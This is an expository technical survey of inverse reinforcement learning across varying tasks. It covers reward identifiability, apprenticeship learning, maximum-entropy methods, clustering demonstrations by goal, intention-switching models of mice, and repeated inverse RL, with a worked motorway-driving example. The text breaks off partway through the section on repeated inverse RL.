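# Inverse reinforcement learning in contextual Markov decision processes: inferring intent across varying tasks

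## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what changes when tasks vary

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from an agent's observed behaviour the reward it pursues. Reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, with a designer specifying a numerical reward and an algorithm searching for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists intent recognition, plan recognition and inverse optimal control as other names for the inverse problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it was minimising, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to recover utility functions from choices.

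One reason to infer a reward is that people find rewards hard to write down. Drivers trade speed against safety and comfort without being able to say how much weight they give each. Another reason is that knowing what a driver cares about may help predict what that driver will do on a road where nobody has observed them. Prediction is the harder use because tasks vary. Roads differ in traffic, patients differ in age and weight, and the observer has demonstrations from only some cases.

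### Rewards, policies and feature expectations

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task with consequences over time. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a car on a motorway, the state might record the car's lane and speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. The actions are to accelerate, brake, hold steady or change lane, and the transition probabilities describe how the traffic moves in response. The environment is everything except the reward, and a task is an environment together with a reward.

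A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. An optimal policy has the highest value available.

Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then $V^{\pi} = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the vector of feature expectations, the expected discounted sum of each feature under the policy. The weights represent what the driver cares about, while $\mu(\pi)$ describes the results of driving a certain way on a given road.

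Suppose that two features matter: "fast", which is 1 whenever the car travels at the speed limit, and "close", which is 1 whenever it is less than two seconds behind the vehicle in front. A slow lorry is ahead, and the driver has three policies to choose from. With $\gamma = 0.9$, invented but possible feature expectations (fast, close) are:

| Policy | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
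| Stay well behind the lorry | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Overtake when a gap opens | (8, 2) | (6, 3) |
| Push through | (10, 5) | (8, 7) |

"Fast" has a weight of 1 and "close" has a weight of $-b$, so $b$ measures how much the driver dislikes following closely. In light traffic the three policies are worth 0, $8-2b$ and $10-5b$. A driver with $b = 1$ overtakes, because that has the highest value, 6.

### The inverse problem and why one task cannot settle it

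Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its modern form. They took an environment and a policy that is optimal in it, and characterised all the rewards that would make the policy optimal. The agent who supplies the behaviour is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert"). Label the demonstrator's action in each state $a_1$, let $P_{a_1}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under those actions, and list the rewards of the states in a vector $R$. The condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out for a general readership, is that for every other action $a$

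$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The factor $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying it by $P_{a_1} - P_a$ compares the expected value of the next state under the demonstrator's action with that under the alternative. The inequality therefore requires that no single deviation, in any state, leads to a higher expected value.

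A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as does any other constant reward. All states then have the same value, so the difference is zero and every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. No behaviour can rule out indifference, because an indifferent agent might do anything. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise a constant reward whenever it is the true reward must misidentify agents who do have preferences.

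Even with constant rewards excluded, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The same paper gives the example of an agent that takes a shortest path to a state $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a state $y$ on the way is rewarding too, though less so, and the agent picks a shortest path through $y$ whenever there is one. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general case geometrically, treating each row of the matrices in Ng and Russell's condition as a point in space. Some non-zero reward explains the policy if and only if there is a plane through the origin with all these points on it or on one side of it. If the plane can tilt and still meet this condition, infinitely many rewards fit, even ignoring their scale.

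In the motorway example, overtaking in light traffic is at least as good as staying behind if $8 - 2b \ge 0$, and at least as good as pushing through if $8 - 2b \ge 10 - 5b$. Both hold for every $b$ from 2/3 to 4. This interval is the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards (here, with the weight on "fast" held at 1) under which the assumed demonstrator would behave as observed. More observations of the same driver on the same road would not shrink it.

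On that road the ambiguity doesn't affect the decision, since overtaking is optimal for every feasible $b$. In heavy traffic, overtaking has a value of $6 - 3b$. A driver with $b = 1$ still overtakes, for a value of 3, whereas a driver with $b = 3$ would get $-3$ from overtaking and so stays behind the lorry. An observer who infers $b = 1$ when the truth is $b = 3$ will therefore act optimally in light traffic but lose 3 units of true reward by overtaking in heavy traffic. The true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one is called the value gap.

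Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the optimal policy. Neither does potential shaping, which adds to each step the discounted gain in some score attached to the states. Identification means narrowing the feasible set to one reward, up to harmless differences like these. Other differences cause trouble because they do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited.

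Ng and Russell chose among the feasible rewards by preferring one that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the next best by a wide margin. They also penalised large rewards, which pushes the reward in most states towards zero. Linear programming finds the solution efficiently. Applied to the three policies above, a margin rule picks $b = 2$, where overtaking in light traffic is worth 4 more than either of the other two policies. At $b = 2$, overtaking in heavy traffic is worth exactly as much as staying behind. The heuristic returns a definite reward, but the question about heavy traffic still can't be answered from the driver's behaviour in light traffic. Twenty-five years of better algorithms have not removed this ambiguity, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from the observation that several distinct rewards can yield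 the same optimal policy.

### Reproducing behaviour without finding the reward

If the aim is only to drive as well as the demonstrator on the same road, the true reward turns out to be unnecessary. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, showed this with an argument that takes one line. Let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's feature expectations, which one can estimate by averaging over recorded drives. If a policy's feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$, then for any weight vector of length at most 1

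$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The two policies have nearly the same value whatever the weights are, including the true ones that nobody knows.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms for finding such a policy. It starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it sets the reward weights to the demonstrator's feature expectations minus those of the learner's current mixture of policies, computes the optimal policy for these weights, and adds that policy to the mixture. If the learner tailgates more than the demonstrator did, "close" gets a negative weight in the next round. After the last round, the learner draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each drive and keeps to it. With $k$ features, on the order of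 $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to come within $\varepsilon$.

The weights here guide the learner towards matching the driver's behaviour. As the match improves, the difference that defines them shrinks towards zero, so the last weight vector need not resemble what the driver cares about. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that the method may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

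The omission starts to matter when the result is applied to heavy traffic. No mixture of the three policies attains the feature expectations (8, 2) there, and the closest attainable point is (6, 3), which means overtaking. Overtaking is wrong for a driver with $b = 3$, but a method that only copies his feature expectations cannot detect the error.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on many state-action pairs to fit a function that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. It needs neither a model of the traffic nor a planner, so it takes little computation, and it may be enough when there are sufficient demonstrations of the situations in which the learner will act. But it learns a habit, such as "pull out behind a lorry when the next lane is clear", without the considerations behind it, so the cloned policy does not adapt when the consequences of pulling out change.

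Ng and Russell argued for inferring rewards because the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as The Gradient quotes them. Cao and colleagues connect this point to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique. Lucas argued that econometric models fitted to people's past decisions fail when the government changes its policy, because people then decide differently. Predicting their decisions under new rules requires knowing their actual rewards, not just some reward that fits the old data. Advocates of inferring rewards sometimes overlook that the learner must still plan with the reward in the new environment, which requires knowing, or being able to learn, how that environment works.

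### Demonstrators who do not always choose the best action

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator is optimal. An optimal demonstrator shows the observer which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is than the others. Real drivers are also inconsistent, and if the model does not allow for mistakes, there may be no nontrivial reward that fits the data.

The usual remedy is an entropy-regularised demonstrator, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and a coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally, bonus included, from then on. Cao and colleagues derive the best policy for such an agent:

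$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}.$$

This is a softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. Suppose that at some moment pulling out is worth 6 and staying put is worth 5. The driver pulls out about 73% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, about 52% of the time with $\lambda = 10$, and almost always with $\lambda = 0.1$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the policy approaches that of the optimal demonstrator.

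When choices vary in this systematic way, their frequencies show the strength of a preference as well as its direction, because the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference in $Q$ divided by $\lambda$. A constant reward can also be ruled out unless the driver chooses uniformly at random. But $Q$ combines the immediate reward with the value expected later, so even perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities in one environment leaves many rewards possible.

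The softmax model can also be derived as a way to choose among the many policies that match the demonstrator's features. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committal distribution that agrees with the data. In Gleave and Toyer's version, the learner seeks the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's. The multipliers that enforce this equality are the reward weights. An algorithm can therefore alternate between computing the softmax policy for the current weights and moving the weights a small step in the direction $\mu_E - \mu(\pi)$, until the features match. Abbeel and Ng's procedure uses this difference itself as the weight vector, which shrinks toward zero as the features match, whereas here the weights accumulate the differences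 and converge.

The word "causal" matters when the environment involves chance. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. An earlier variant maximises the entropy of entire trajectories, which also counts the randomness of the traffic. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modelled agent favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Gleave and Toyer also mention Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all compatible rewards. It represents ambiguity more openly, but when they wrote, it had worked only in fairly simple environments.

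### Contextual Markov decision processes

To speak precisely about varying tasks one needs an object that contains all of them. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied it. A contextual Markov decision process has a set of contexts $C$ and a mapping that assigns to each context $c$ a Markov decision process,

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, P_c, R_c, \gamma),$$

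together with a starting distribution. The states and actions are the same in every context; the transition probabilities and the reward may differ. (Hallak and colleagues worked with episodes of finite length and had no discount factor. The discounted form above is the one that Belogolovsky and colleagues use.)

A context, unlike a state, stays fixed for a whole episode. In Belogolovsky and colleagues' medical example, a patient's heart rate and blood pressure belong to the state, since treatment changes them from hour to hour, while age and weight belong to the context. Hallak and colleagues object to adding age to the state to form a single large decision process. No treatment moves a patient from one age to another, so the process would split into disconnected pieces, and they argue that writing it as one process makes it harder to generalise.

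They studied the forward problem, using the example of a website as the learner and its visitors as the contexts. The website has no record of a visitor's age or gender, so it infers the visitor's type from the first few clicks and adapts what it shows. For simplicity, they let only the transitions depend on the context and kept the reward the same. Later work on inverse reinforcement learning used their definition to study how to infer the reward from behaviour.

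The definition is still in use, though its restriction to fixed contexts has critics. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, separates contexts that the environment imposes, such as the weight of a payload or a country's speed limits, from those that arise from the agent's own activity, such as the charge left in a robot's battery. The second kind changes during an episode, so Hallak and colleagues' definition does not cover it.

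### What has to stay the same

Hallak and colleagues note that with $K$ observable contexts and no further assumption, one can simply learn $K$ separate models. In the inverse problem, however, if the reward may vary freely with the context, demonstrations in one context constrain the reward only in that context. The feasible reward set for a context without demonstrations then contains every possible reward, however much data comes from other contexts. Any claim about an undemonstrated task therefore rests on an assumption that something stays constant across contexts. Here, "intent" means the part of the problem that stays constant, and researchers have made different assumptions about which part that is.

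The simplest choice is to hold the reward fixed while the environment changes, so that $R_c = R$ while $P_c$ varies. A driver might have the same priorities in light and heavy traffic, for instance. Each additional environment then provides more evidence about the same unknown reward. In the example, $b$ was between 2/3 and 4. Seeing the driver overtake in heavy traffic as well would narrow that range to between 2/3 and 2, while seeing him stay behind would narrow it to between 2 and 4. A looser version fixes only part of the reward, such as a general regard for other road users, and lets each task add a known goal.

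Alternatively, the reward changes with a context that the learner can see, while the rule connecting them stays fixed. For example, a driver may dislike following another car closely much more in the rain than in dry weather. Belogolovsky and colleagues write $R_c(s) = f(c) \cdot \phi(s)$ and assume in their theory that $f$ is linear, with $f(c) = c^{T}W$. If $d$ numbers describe the context and there are $k$ features, the unknown is a $d \times k$ matrix $W$, however many contexts there are. Knowing the feature weights exactly at $d$ linearly independent contexts would determine $W$, and therefore the reward in every context.

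This economy carries a risk, because the assumed rule may be wrong between the demonstrated contexts. Let $c$ run from 0 on a dry road to 1 in a downpour, and suppose that demonstrations have established $b = 1$ at the dry end and $b = 3$ at the wet end. A linear rule gives $b = 1.5$ in a drizzle with $c = 0.25$, so the learner overtakes in heavy traffic. But the driver may become cautious as soon as it rains, with $b = 3$ from then on, in which case he would stay behind the lorry. Both rules fit the demonstrations perfectly. Demonstrations in more contexts can refute an assumed rule if no $W$ explains the behaviour, but agreement at the demonstrated contexts never proves that the rule holds between them.

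In the remaining case, the reward depends on something the learner cannot see. For example, cars on the same road may be heading for different destinations, and the recordings are unlabelled. The learner has to infer the goal of each drive and each goal's reward together, and sometimes the number of goals as well. A small set of recurring goals may stay constant across drives, or there may be a constant pattern in how goals resemble one another.

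The three problems differ in what a learner can do in a new task. Zero-shot transfer means acting well there without any demonstration. This may be possible when the reward is shared and the learner knows the new environment, or when the learner can see the context and trusts the rule. It is generally hopeless when the goal is hidden. Biedenkapp gives a minimal example: context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. An agent that cannot see the context cannot tell which action is right, and if both contexts are equally common, every policy available to it earns one half on average. An ordinary reinforcement learner could try an action and observe the reward, but in the inverse problem the learner sees no reward. It has to get the missing information from a few demonstrations of the new task, and using them to act well is called few-shot transfer.

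## Separating several goals in a mixed set of demonstrations

An early way to learn from several tasks at once was to give them all the same reward weights. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) used this approach to plan a mobile robot's routes over terrain it had never crossed. Engineers at the time turned what a robot perceived, such as slope or vegetation, into travel costs by hand, and adjusted the numbers until the routes looked right. Ratliff and colleagues' algorithm instead took several maps, each with a teacher's example route, and searched for a single weight vector $w$ that made every example the best route on its own map.

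Being the best is not quite enough, since zero weights make every route the best. The teacher's route must therefore beat each alternative by a margin, which grows with the alternative's loss $L_i(\pi)$, for instance the number of cells it crosses that the teacher's route avoids. Let $\mu_i(\pi)$ be the feature expectations of policy $\pi$ on map $i$ and $\mu_i^E$ those of the teacher. In its simplest form, the problem is

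$$\min_w\ \frac{\kappa}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{\pi}\big[w\cdot\mu_i(\pi)+L_i(\pi)\big]-w\cdot\mu_i^E\Big).$$

The term for a map is zero if the teacher's route beats the alternatives by the full margin and positive otherwise, while $\kappa$ sets the penalty on large weights. In each round, an ordinary route planner plans a route on every map, with the loss added as a bonus for straying from the teacher's route. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the features that the teacher's route has more of than the planner's.

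Ratliff and colleagues trained a planner on satellite images reduced to five colour classes. One example path along a road was enough to make it follow roads in a different region, and one through woodland made it keep to the trees. On a second map, built from laser readings, they also tried behavioural cloning. The classifier predicted the teacher's next step correctly 70 to 85% of the time, but the routes built from its predictions were poor.

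Ratliff and colleagues call their method agnostic about whether a real reward produced the behaviour. They wanted weights that predict routes, and they tested only those predictions. They trained the road-follower and the tree-hugger separately, knowing which example served which purpose. If both examples had been in one training set, a single weight vector would have had to compromise. On the motorway, averaging a driver with $b=1$ and one with $b=3$ gives $b=2$, which describes a driver who is indifferent about overtaking in heavy traffic, although both real drivers have a clear preference.

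### Sorting demonstrations by the rewards that explain them

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, studied demonstrations that are not labelled by goal. In their example, a driver goes to the shop carefully one day and rushes to a meeting the next, and the recordings do not show the goal of each drive. They assume that there are at most $K$ goals (which they call "intentions"), that each trajectory (the states and actions of one drive) serves a single goal throughout, and that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy.

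If the drives had labels, the problem would split into $K$ ordinary inverse problems. If the rewards were available, Bayes' rule would supply the labels. Expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for missing data, starts from random guesses and alternates between the two. Its first step computes the responsibility of each goal $j$ for each trajectory $\xi_i$, which is the probability that the trajectory served that goal:

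$$z_{ij}=\frac{\rho_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_j}(a|s)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\rho_l\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_{\theta_l}(a|s)}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the current guess at the goal's reward weights and $\rho_j$ its share of the drives. The second step sets each share to the average responsibility, and refits each reward to all the drives, with drive $i$ counting $z_{ij}$ times:

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_i z_{ij}\log\Pr(\xi_i|\theta).$$

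To illustrate one round on the motorway, suppose that each drive includes two lorries in heavy traffic, and that the driver makes a separate softmax choice among the three policies at each lorry, with $\lambda=1$. The current guesses are a hurried goal with $b=1$ and a cautious one with $b=3$, with equal shares. A hurried driver overtakes with probability 0.84 and stays behind with probability 0.04, while a cautious driver overtakes with probability 0.05 and stays behind with probability 0.95. The probability that a drive belongs to the hurried goal is then 0.997 if the driver overtakes both lorries, 0.002 if the driver stays behind both, and 0.44 if the driver overtakes one and stays behind the other.

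If these three drives are all the data, the hurried goal's share falls to 0.48. Its refitted $b$ rises to about 1.5, while the cautious goal's falls to about 2.5. The two estimates move closer together because the ambiguous drive counts partly in both fits. The next round computes new responsibilities from these values.

For a new driver, the learner computes the same responsibilities from a short recording, uses them as weights to average the rewards, and plans once for the averaged reward. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, this maximises the expected value over the goals the driver may have. This few-shot transfer depends on the new driver's goal being among those already found.

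Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a driving simulator in which a person imitated four kinds of driver, from a safe one to one who hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. They gave the learner part of a drive by the "student", who avoids collisions but tolerates going off-road. Clustering the earlier drives first produced better policies than learning from the new drive alone or pooling all the drives as if they came from one kind of driver.

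### Sharing a population instead of a reward

Under this clustering, two drivers either have the same reward or have nothing in common. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration its own reward, drawn from a shared distribution. This distribution is unknown, so the learner starts with a prior over possible distributions and updates it using all the demonstrations. If most drivers dislike following closely, the estimate for a driver with only a short recording shifts toward the same dislike.

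An experiment on randomly generated tasks, with one 50-step demonstration per task, compared this hierarchical model with an otherwise similar one that assumes a common reward. The common-reward model still found policies that beat the noisy demonstrators, but as the number of tasks grew, its results slowly worsened and the hierarchical model's advantage increased.

They also considered the softmax demonstrator "rather awkward and hard to justify" and offered an alternative. The observer states a prior over how much value the demonstrator's policy gives up, infers which policies could have produced the recording, and computes how much value each policy would lose under each candidate reward. The observer then gives more probability to rewards under which the likely policies lose little. With a finite list of candidates, the expected error in the estimated values shrinks roughly as the inverse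 square root of the number of sampled policies.

A year later, Choi and Kim objected in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* that the hierarchical model does not group demonstrators who want the same thing, while expectation-maximisation requires the number of goals in advance. They put a Dirichlet process prior on the rewards, which allows any number of clusters but makes a drive more likely to join a large one. Their sampler updates the cluster assignment of one drive at a time. It proposes an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of other drives in it, or a new cluster with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. If eight other drives are in one cluster and three in another, and $\alpha=1$, the proposal probabilities are 8/12, 3/12 and 1/12. A new cluster gets a random reward from the prior. The drive moves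 if its likelihood under the proposed reward is at least as high as under the old one, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. The sampler then adjusts each cluster's reward slightly, using the gradient of its posterior probability.

Choi and Kim tested this on a simulated highway with three driving styles and three short drives per style. The value gaps below are averages over ten data sets.

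| Method | Value gap, recorded drives | Value gap, new drive | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to every drive | 0.52 | 0.41 | none |
| Expectation-maximisation, $K=3$ | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| Expectation-maximisation, $K=6$ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.1 |

Expectation-maximisation did worst when given the correct number of goals. It used only 2.2 clusters on average, so in some runs drivers with opposite tastes shared a reward. Choi and Kim attribute its errors to local optima, solutions that no small change improves. Spare clusters probably helped by giving the algorithm more starting points. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) address this weakness in *LiMIIRL* by grouping the demonstrations by their features before the first round. They prove that this starting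 point is near-optimal if the kinds of behaviour are sufficiently far apart.

The other difficulty is computing time, because judging a candidate reward requires working out how someone with that reward would act. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) saves time by improving the rewards only partially before it regroups the demonstrations. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a neural network learn reward features that all goals share, adds a small separate network for each goal, and infers the number of goals with a prior closely related to Choi and Kim's. (Other neural methods replace the list of goals with a continuous variable.)

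In *Contextual Policies Enable Efficient and Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Populations*, Tanskanen, Rajani and colleagues (2024) train a single policy in advance. It takes the reward parameters as its context and acts well for any of them, so it can be reused to fit each individual. In a navigation task and the battle game Derk, the method recovered the distinct preferences of simulated players. It took substantially less time than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which solves a new reinforcement learning problem for each player. These results could be checked because the simulated players' preferences were known, but real players may have preferences that the chosen family of rewards doesn't include.

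| Method | Shared | Separate | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | One set of weights | Maps and destinations | One |
| Expectation-maximisation | $K$ rewards and their shares | Each drive's responsibilities | Fixed in advance |
| Hierarchical prior | A distribution of rewards | Each demonstration's reward and consistency | One per demonstration |
| Dirichlet process | A growing list of rewards | Each drive's cluster | Inferred |
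| Contextual policy | The solution to the planning problem | Each individual's reward | One per individual |

### Rewards that switch within an episode

All these methods assume that the goal stays the same throughout a demonstration. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) give a counterexample in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*. A driver is taking the highway to lunch when an electronic toll comes into effect, and he switches to another route. No single reward fits the whole drive, but one may fit his driving before the toll took effect and another his driving afterward.

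Researchers who study animals have the same problem, since a thirsty mouse's goal changes once it drinks. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models the sequence of goals as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next goal depends only on the present one. The chain does not track how long the mouse has gone without water. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces it with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a summary of the episode so far and outputs a probability for each goal at every step. Responsibilities are now computed for each step, with goal $k$'s responsibility proportional to the network's probability for $k$ times the probability of the observed action under reward $k$. As before, the algorithm then refits each reward to the weighted data.

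Sheng and colleagues used recordings of ten water-deprived mice that each spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes, where a port supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. With three goals, their model recovered one reward that leads to the water port, one that leads back to the entrance, and one with no clear destination, which they call exploration. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, a 2025 method that adds memory by treating each short history as a separate state. Histories of two nodes produce 16,129 states.

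The same model divided recordings of people operating a robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, without labels. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) drops the assumption of one goal at a time and lets the weights on a set of reusable behaviour patterns vary over time. The method extends to freely moving mice, but calculating rewards requires a value function that is tractable only when the states are discrete.

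### When an extra cluster is a real goal

Adding clusters never worsens the best achievable fit to the demonstrations, because the algorithm can leave a new cluster empty or copy an old one. In an early test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues looked for five clusters in data from two demonstrators, one who walked around puddles and one who ignored them. They got two distinct policies and three copies. Such duplicates don't harm prediction and are easy to spot.

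Near-duplicate clusters are harder to judge. Choi and Kim recorded four styles of play in the video game Mario Bros, with three trajectories each, and their method returned five clusters because it divided the trajectories of the player who hunts enemies and avoids coins between two clusters. Both rewards put the maximum weight of 1 on killing enemies, but the weight on coins was −1 in one cluster and −0.42 in the other, which contained a single trajectory. Three recordings are too few to tell whether the player dislikes coins less on some days or one run happened to pass more of them. A Dirichlet process can't settle this by itself either, because under its prior the expected number of clusters keeps growing as data accumulate.

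Held-out likelihood, the usual safeguard against fitting noise, does not clearly show how many goals to use. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues' score rises from −0.87 with one goal to −0.65 with three, −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. They say the score plateaus from four onwards and choose three, partly because the task has two obvious purposes and partly to allow comparison with SWIRL. On the robot data, the score climbs from −2.52 to −0.82 without levelling off, but beyond four goals the segments pick out passing adjustments of the gripper and are too brief to name.

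One reason may be that their network receives the current action as well as the current state. If the held-out score uses the resulting goal probabilities, the network can infer a goal from the action that the goal is supposed to predict, and extra goals give it more ways to match that action. The exploration reward also calls for caution. Mice do explore, but a cluster of leftover steps that the other two rewards fail to explain would also lack a clear destination.

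A simulation with known goals avoids some of this guesswork. Sheng and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent becomes more likely to abandon its goal each time it meets a barrier. Their model had the lowest error in estimating the reward for the "abandon" goal, at 5.60, compared with 6.12 for the Markov chain and 6.74 for a method with a single reward. They claim the lowest error for the original goal too, but the single-reward method did better there, with 2.06 against their 2.40. Predicting the switches between goals more accurately did not improve the estimate of every reward.

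A wrong model of the demonstrator can also produce clusters. A softmax policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to $\lambda$, so doubling both leaves behaviour unchanged. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, like Choi and Kim, assume the same $\lambda$ for every demonstrator. Two drivers with identical priorities will then appear to have different rewards if one is twice as erratic, and with enough data the method will put them in different clusters. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf avoid this by giving each demonstration its own consistency parameter and requiring the rewards to add up to one. Sheng and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans as if the present goal would last forever. A mouse that considers the journey home when choosing its path to the water does not fit either reward, and may seem to have a third.

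When the reward can change at every step, a good fit provides no evidence for the inferred rewards. For any behaviour $\pi_t(a|s)$, the reward $r_t(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_t(a|s)$ makes exactly that behaviour optimal for an entropy-regularised demonstrator, since the value of every state is then zero. Inferring the goals therefore requires some restriction on how the reward changes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the explanation with the fewest switches. This rules out switches that aren't needed to explain the behaviour, but an animal may change its goal more often than that.

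A stronger test is to change the environment, for instance by closing a corridor in the labyrinth. Once a thirsty mouse has learned of the closure, a reward function that values reaching water predicts which detour the mouse will take, but a summary of its old habits does not.

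## One unknown purpose across a sequence of tasks

Changing the environment, for example by closing a corridor, can help an observer infer a reward as well as test one already inferred. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the observer change the environment between demonstrations in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a psychologist might rebuild a maze for the same mouse. A year later, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) had a learner act on a human's behalf in one task after another in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and asked how often it would do something the human considers wrong.

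In this later model, the human's reward in each task is the sum of two parts,

$$Y = \theta + R.$$

The learner knows the environment and the task reward $R$, which changes from task to task. Only the human knows the other part, $\theta$, which stays the same in every task. When a car parks, for instance, $R$ might reward it for ending up in the space, while $\theta$ contains the general principles of good driving, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. In the motorway example, the weight of 1 on "fast" can serve as the task reward, and the unknown $\theta$ is the weight $-b$ on "close".

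### Which differences in θ matter

Suppose $\theta$ and $R$ assign a number to each state. If $\theta'$ equals $\theta$ plus a constant, every policy gains the same amount in every task, so the best policies remain the best. Amin and colleagues prove that any other difference between $\theta$ and $\theta'$ changes which policies are best in at least one possible task.

If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by more than a constant, then some states $i$ and $j$ satisfy $\theta(i)-\theta'(i) < \theta(j)-\theta'(j)$. Let $R = -\theta'$. For a human with $\theta'$, every state is worth zero, so every policy is optimal. For a human with $\theta$, state $j$ is worth more than state $i$. Let $j$ be impossible to leave, and let the human in $i$ choose between staying and moving to $j$. The human with $\theta$ must move, but for the human with $\theta'$ staying is also optimal. Their sets of optimal policies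 therefore differ, which completes the proof.

The learner can therefore set $\theta$ to zero in a reference state and try to find its other values exactly. Potential shaping is not a source of ambiguity here because a shaping term depends on two successive states, whereas these rewards each depend on a single state.

The known task reward also removes the ambiguity about the scale of $\theta$. Amin and Singh's earlier model has no $R$, so a reward and its double lead to the same behaviour in every environment. With $R$ in the sum, the learner can measure $\theta$ in the units of $R$. This assumes that the human counts every task reward at its stated value, or at least scales them all by the same factor. If a driver counts them all at half their stated value, doubling $\theta$ describes the same behaviour, but the model doesn't fit a driver who gives some task rewards more weight than others.

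### When the learner chooses the tasks

When the learner may choose both the environment and $R$, Amin and colleagues use a single environment. In every state except the reference state, the human can either stay or move to the reference state and remain there for a reward of zero. The human stays in state $s$ if $\theta(s)+R(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. By changing $R(s)$ from task to task, the learner varies the human's reward for staying.

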